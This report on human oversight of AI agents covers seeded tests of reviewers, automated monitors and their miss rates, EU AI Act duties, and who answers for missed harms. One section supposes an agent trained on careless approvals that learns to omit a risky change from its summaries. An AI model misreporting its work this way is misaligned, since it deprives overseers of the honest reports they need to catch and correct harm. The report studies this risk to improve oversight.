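With eight engineers taking two tests a week each, 62 tests take about four weeks. If engineers still read all 5,000 of the week's actions, these tests raise the share of dangerous ones from 0.5% to 0.8%. People catch more problems when problems are less rare, so the tests will slightly overstate how much engineers normally catch. Measuring the catch rate for each of the four types of danger to within ten percentage points would take about 250 tests, or nearly four months.

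Testers need to report results separately for each type of problem because the mix in a test rarely matches the mix in real use. Suppose engineers catch 95% of dangerous deletions and 40% of leaks. In a test with equal numbers of each, they would catch 67.5% overall. If 90% of real problems are deletions and the rest are leaks, they would catch 89.5% in real use, but someone who saw only that figure would not know that most leaks get through.

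Judging individuals takes far more data. In a team of eight engineers who each have a true catch rate of 80%, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will score 13 or lower out of 20. Buser and colleagues calculated how many tests each screener needed for a given reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 to 189 tests, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.8, which they recommend before a score has consequences for anyone, required 159 to 324. At two tests a week, an engineer would need about a year and a half to complete 159 tests.

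### Warning signs between tests

Patterns in ordinary records can be a reason to test sooner. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, disagreement that declines over time, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They have not tested whether these patterns predict misses.

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for using review time as a measure, since people spent longer on tasks where they caught a hidden defect. Software that counts keystrokes would have misleadingly rated the more successful work as less active, because people went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have stopped typing to read and think.

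Counting requests for evidence can also mislead. Participants made at least one extra check on about 92% of the defective tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, yet they resolved nearly twice as many defects in the second. They had become better at choosing checks and interpreting the results. A team that counted checks would have missed this improvement. It would learn more by reading a sample of the checks and asking whether each one could have exposed a problem.

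Another possible sign is how often reviewers leave comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed code review at a company that had told its staff to double their output. Reviews with a written comment fell as a share of all reviews while the share of silent approvals stayed flat, so silent approvals made up a growing share of the remaining human reviews. This shift is a reason to investigate, but careful reviewers may have nothing to add to good code, and automated reviewers may already have made the obvious comments.

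These measures can stop working once people know that managers use them. Engineers with a minimum review time can leave the window open while they do something else, and those with a target for overrides may refuse harmless commands to meet it. Some airports reward or punish screeners for their TIP scores, which gives screeners a reason to hunt for the flaws in fictional images. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this problem and about surveillance. The team can lower both risks by collecting only what it needs, deleting it after a fixed time and, as with tests of unassisted skill, reporting results only for the group. It should also keep checking the measures against seeded tests.

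*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as either largely conceptual or limited to controlled studies that use mostly artificial tasks and indirect measures. The team's own results are therefore a better basis for a warning threshold than someone else's experiment.

### When approvals become training data

Careless approvals could also affect the agent if its developer treats them as evidence of good work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training rewards the agent for producing such work, and the next reviewers see even less that prompts them to look closely.

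Suppose an agent completes a task but also changes a shared setting, which may cause trouble. It can mention the change in its summary or leave it out. The approval rates below are invented.

| Reviewer | Approves if the summary mentions the change | Approves if the summary omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary and the code | 60% | 30% |
| Reads only the summary | 60% | 95% |

If every reviewer reads the code, training on approvals favours the honest summary. If a share *s* of reviewers read only the summary, the omission gets more approvals when

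0.30(1 − *s*) + 0.95*s* > 0.60,

which is true once *s* exceeds about 46%. Nobody has to intend this result. It follows from treating approval as a measure of quality when many reviewers can't see the difference.

This is an argument, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that has measured the whole loop. They do cite evidence that people prefer AI models that agree with them, which makes the reward step plausible. A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from careful reviewers and the other on approvals from hurried reviewers, and compare how often each leaves a known risk out of its summaries.

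Until someone runs that test, developers can take the easy precaution of checking approvals against seeded tests before training on them. If reviewers miss most seeded dangers late in the day, their approvals from those hours are weak evidence that the agent did well. Developers can also base rewards on outcomes that don't depend on a reviewer's attention, such as whether anyone later had to reverse the change.

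### Responding to a bad result

The team should decide before testing which results will trigger a change, because they will be tempted to explain away a bad score afterwards. The right response depends on where the misses occur.

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers catch dangers early in a session and miss them later | Too much work | Send them fewer cases, and add breaks or rotation |
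| Rested engineers miss one type of danger and can't explain it | Missing knowledge | Train them on that type and retest with new cases |
| Engineers catch what the monitor flags, but it flags too little | The threshold is too high | Lower it, if engineers can handle the extra alarms |
| The monitor catches most dangers and engineers approve them anyway | Human approval undoes the monitor's work | Block automatically and let users appeal |
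| Both miss the same dangers | No working safeguard | Restrict what the agent can do |

Retraining can easily seem more effective than it is. If the team retrains only the engineers with the lowest scores, most will probably do better next time even if the training was useless, because bad luck contributed to their first result. Retraining a random half of the low scorers first, and comparing them with the other half, would show whether it helps.

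Lowering the threshold can also let more dangers through. In Turan's model, this eventually happens as more cases go to a reviewer who tires, so the team should repeat the joint test after any change.

Restricting the agent sacrifices more work than any other response in the table, but it is the only one that doesn't depend on catching the next mistake. If engineers and the monitor both miss most leaked passwords, the team can remove the agent's access to passwords that day and restore it once the safeguards pass a new set of tests.

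## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

Suppose an engineer on the coding team approves a command that deletes customer records. The engineer is easy to blame because their name is in the log. But if the team's tests had already shown that its engineers miss most dangerous commands late in the day, their manager knew that someone would eventually approve one. Blaming whoever was on duty would be unfair, and the next engineer would be just as likely to make the same mistake.

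### When it is fair to hold an overseer responsible

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How the coding team could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does | The stop button pauses the agent but not the jobs it has started |
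| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy | The prompt does not show which database the command will change |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out | Hundreds of prompts leave the engineer too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | The engineer's bonus depends on how quickly the agent's work ships |

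On this account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible. An engineer who knew that the database was live and didn't care is responsible for the loss, despite being a poor overseer, but one who had no way of knowing is not. Competence and time matter to these conditions because they affect whether someone meets them. A trained engineer is more likely to know what to do, and one with only a few seconds may not be able to find out.

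The account divides responsibility for the crash in Tempe between the operator and Uber. The operator could see the road and reach the brake, and she chose to stream a television show. Uber could also have reduced the risk, but it had removed the second operator and rarely reviewed the recordings. An operator whose mind had wandered would have a better excuse. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person can't stay attentive.

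People's sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. These feelings can be mistaken, but they suggest that overseers won't feel answerable for the result if an approval screen gives them no realistic alternative to "approve".

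An employer can undermine the fourth condition without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to check a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the strongest candidates. An engineer who reviews the agent's work while trying to meet a release deadline has a similar conflict. Sterz and colleagues also suggest, though not as an experimental finding, that paperwork may discourage intervention. If engineers have to file a report when they refuse a command but not when they approve one, they may approve commands they have doubts about.

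The team can reduce the imbalance by asking for a short explanation of a random sample of approvals as well as refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements. The team should promise not to penalise reasonable stops that turn out to be unnecessary, since about half of the full pipeline's alarms would be false. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to understand their responsibilities clearly, so engineers should know in advance which mistakes they will answer for.

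### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Its rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others serve listed purposes, such as hiring and remote face recognition. A coding agent that tidies up branches probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants normally is.

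The European Commission's *Article 14* makes the provider responsible for designing the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, and override it. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state. If an agent is halfway through a database change, pausing it is not enough to do this.

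Article 14 only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak remedy, since studies have found that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article singles out one psychological problem when exhaustion and poor motivation matter too. A provider could do more by hiding the machine's output until the overseer has made a first judgement, which the article neither requires nor forbids.

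For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. They must keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers when they will be subject to it. If a system on the high-risk list makes or assists decisions about people, deployers must tell those people.

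These articles cover three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions fairly well but have no direct equivalent of fitting intentions. A company could give its overseers training and a stop button, then pay them by the number of cases they clear.

### When these duties apply

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and a year later for those in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Older guides can therefore mislead. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, for example, told companies to plan for August 2026 unless the law changed.

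The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also exempts high-risk systems from the new duties if they are on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption covers further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

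Every provider and deployer, including the coding team if it works in the EU, must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use AI systems. The July amendment weakened this duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the amendment states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

### What the law leaves open

Neither oversight article specifies the minimum share of problems overseers must catch, how often they must practise, or their maximum workload. If one person reviews 400 rejected job applications in an eight-hour day, they have 72 seconds for each, and the articles do not specify whether that is enough. US reactor operators, by contrast, have fixed schedules for drills and examinations.

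There are good reasons not to set a single catch rate for everything from medical devices to hiring software. Catch rates depend on the mix of cases, so a company could pass by testing easy ones. But the vagueness leaves companies unsure what to do. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight, even where a company has followed a technical standard. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, which may settle some of these questions.

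The vagueness may also discourage testing. A company whose tests show that its overseers miss most problems would probably struggle to convince a court that its oversight was effective, while a company that never tested would have no results to explain. A rule requiring companies to measure and disclose what share of problems their overseers catch would remove the advantage of not testing, even if it set no target.

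### Green's objection to relying on overseers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, preserving human discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input.

His first criticism is that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Automation bias makes people tend to defer to algorithms, and when they do overrule one, they often do so badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations don't reliably help, since they can lead people to trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong.

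The second criticism is that a promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable and shifts blame from the leaders who choose them to the people who operate them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending, relying on their discretion to correct its errors. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that the program cannot improve sentences if it is not allowed to change them.

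In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. But the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have investigated further, but they had not chosen such an unreliable tool.

The first criticism has better support than the second. Anthropic's experiment found a similar weakness in people approving commands, although people do not always fail. Green cites a study in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. On the second criticism, the two cases show that a promise of oversight can lead a government to adopt a system it would otherwise reject, but not how often this happens.

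Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that staff can oversee it, preferably from experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. He does not want to leave the algorithm in charge without people, but he would hold overseers less accountable if nobody could reasonably have expected them to do the task. For a company, the demand for evidence is the most useful part of his proposal. Article 14 partly addresses Green's concern by requiring oversight to be effective, but neither it nor Article 26 explicitly requires testing people and the system together.

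### Other reasons to involve people

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies roles for a person besides correcting errors, including justifying decisions, protecting dignity and providing accountability. A person who misses many errors might still be valuable in one of these other roles.

Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But a person who could not have changed the outcome becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The need for accountability is therefore a better argument for naming a manager who controls the system and its budget than for having a junior employee approve every case.

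The case for letting people challenge decisions (contestability) is stronger because it doesn't depend on the overseer noticing the error. A rejected applicant may know that the system has confused them with someone else, which a reviewer could easily miss among hundreds of files, and can give the reviewer a specific claim to check. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the harm has already happened by the time they do. Appeals are therefore useful for decisions that can be reversed, but they can't replace prevention.

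Dignity can also justify human involvement that does not improve accuracy. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and a defendant may get respect from a judge who listens that they would not get from a score. A person who clicks "approve" after four seconds only appears to show that respect, so protecting dignity takes time and attention, just as catching errors does. Dignity gives the coding team no reason to keep people approving shell commands, because those commands do not evaluate anyone.

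These replies are closer to Green's position than they appear. Crootof and colleagues also reject "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and want policymakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines.

### Who answers for a monitor's miss

Suppose the coding team replaces manual approval with an automated monitor, which then allows a command that deletes customer records. No engineer saw the command, so none of them could have refused it. Most of the responsibility moves to the people who chose the monitor and decided what the agent could do.

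| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who gave the agent its task | The request and any access they grant | Giving the agent access it did not need, or ignoring a warning |
| The manager who adopted the monitor | Its threshold, the agent's permissions and the backups | Accepting a miss rate without limiting the damage |
| The monitor's supplier | Its accuracy and updates | Overstating its catch rate, or changing it without notice |
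| The agent's developer | The agent's behaviour | Failing to fix or disclose a known fault |

A missed dangerous action does not prove that anyone was at fault. If the manager knew that the monitor missed 17% of dangerous actions, had evidence that engineers missed more, and kept good backups, adopting the monitor was reasonable. The same decision would be hard to defend if the manager had measured neither miss rate, even if the monitor was better than the engineers. The team should name the responsible manager before it adopts the monitor.

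Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent passes work to another company's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations to work out where their control ends and who can act on each risk beyond it. The coding team can block its agent's request to a supplier, but it may be unable to stop the supplier's agent once it has started. The contract should therefore give the team access to the relevant logs and name someone who can stop the work.

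Moral responsibility does not determine who pays compensation. The EU withdrew its proposed rules on AI liability (*Humanwashing*, 2026), so who pays depends on contracts, national law and existing product liability rules.

Replacing human approval may still be lawful for a high-risk system. Apart from the two-person rule, Article 14 does not seem to require a person to approve each action, as long as people can effectively monitor, override and stop the system. However, EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing. Green quotes UK guidance that such a decision remains restricted even if a person rubber-stamps it.

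After the monitor or a human reviewer misses a harmful action, an auditor should be able to reconstruct what happened. The record should include the user's request, the command and its result, the evidence the monitor received, and the monitor's version, threshold and verdict. If a person made the decision, the auditor also needs to know what was on their screen, how long they took and how many cases they had already judged. The auditor should also ask for the record of the decision to adopt the monitor and the test results the manager had at the time. Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for irreversible actions, because the damage can take longer to discover.

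### An audit checklist

The legal duties in this table apply to high-risk systems from the dates above. The coding team's agent is probably not high-risk, but the good practice is suitable for that team too.

| Subject | Legal duty | Good practice to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Overseers have the necessary competence and training (Article 26) | Scores without the automation, and a practice schedule |
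| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output (Article 14) | A copy of what the overseer sees |
| Authority | Overseers can override the system and stop it safely (Articles 14 and 26) | Results of a stop drill, and a written promise not to penalise reasonable stops |
| Automation bias | The provider enables overseers to remain aware of it (Article 14) | The catch rate when the machine's advice is wrong |
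| Workload | Overseers have the necessary support, with no fixed limit on cases (Article 26) | Cases per person, with catch rates early and late in a shift |
| Detection | Oversight is effective, with no minimum catch rate (Article 14) | Seeded-test results for people, the monitor and both together |
| Records | The deployer keeps logs for at least six months (Article 26) | The monitor's version and threshold, and a review of some approvals |
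| Incidents | The deployer suspends a system that may present a risk, and reports serious incidents (Article 26) | A named person who can suspend the system, and a deputy |
| People affected | The deployer informs workers and people subject to listed high-risk uses (Article 26) | An appeal to someone who can change the decision |
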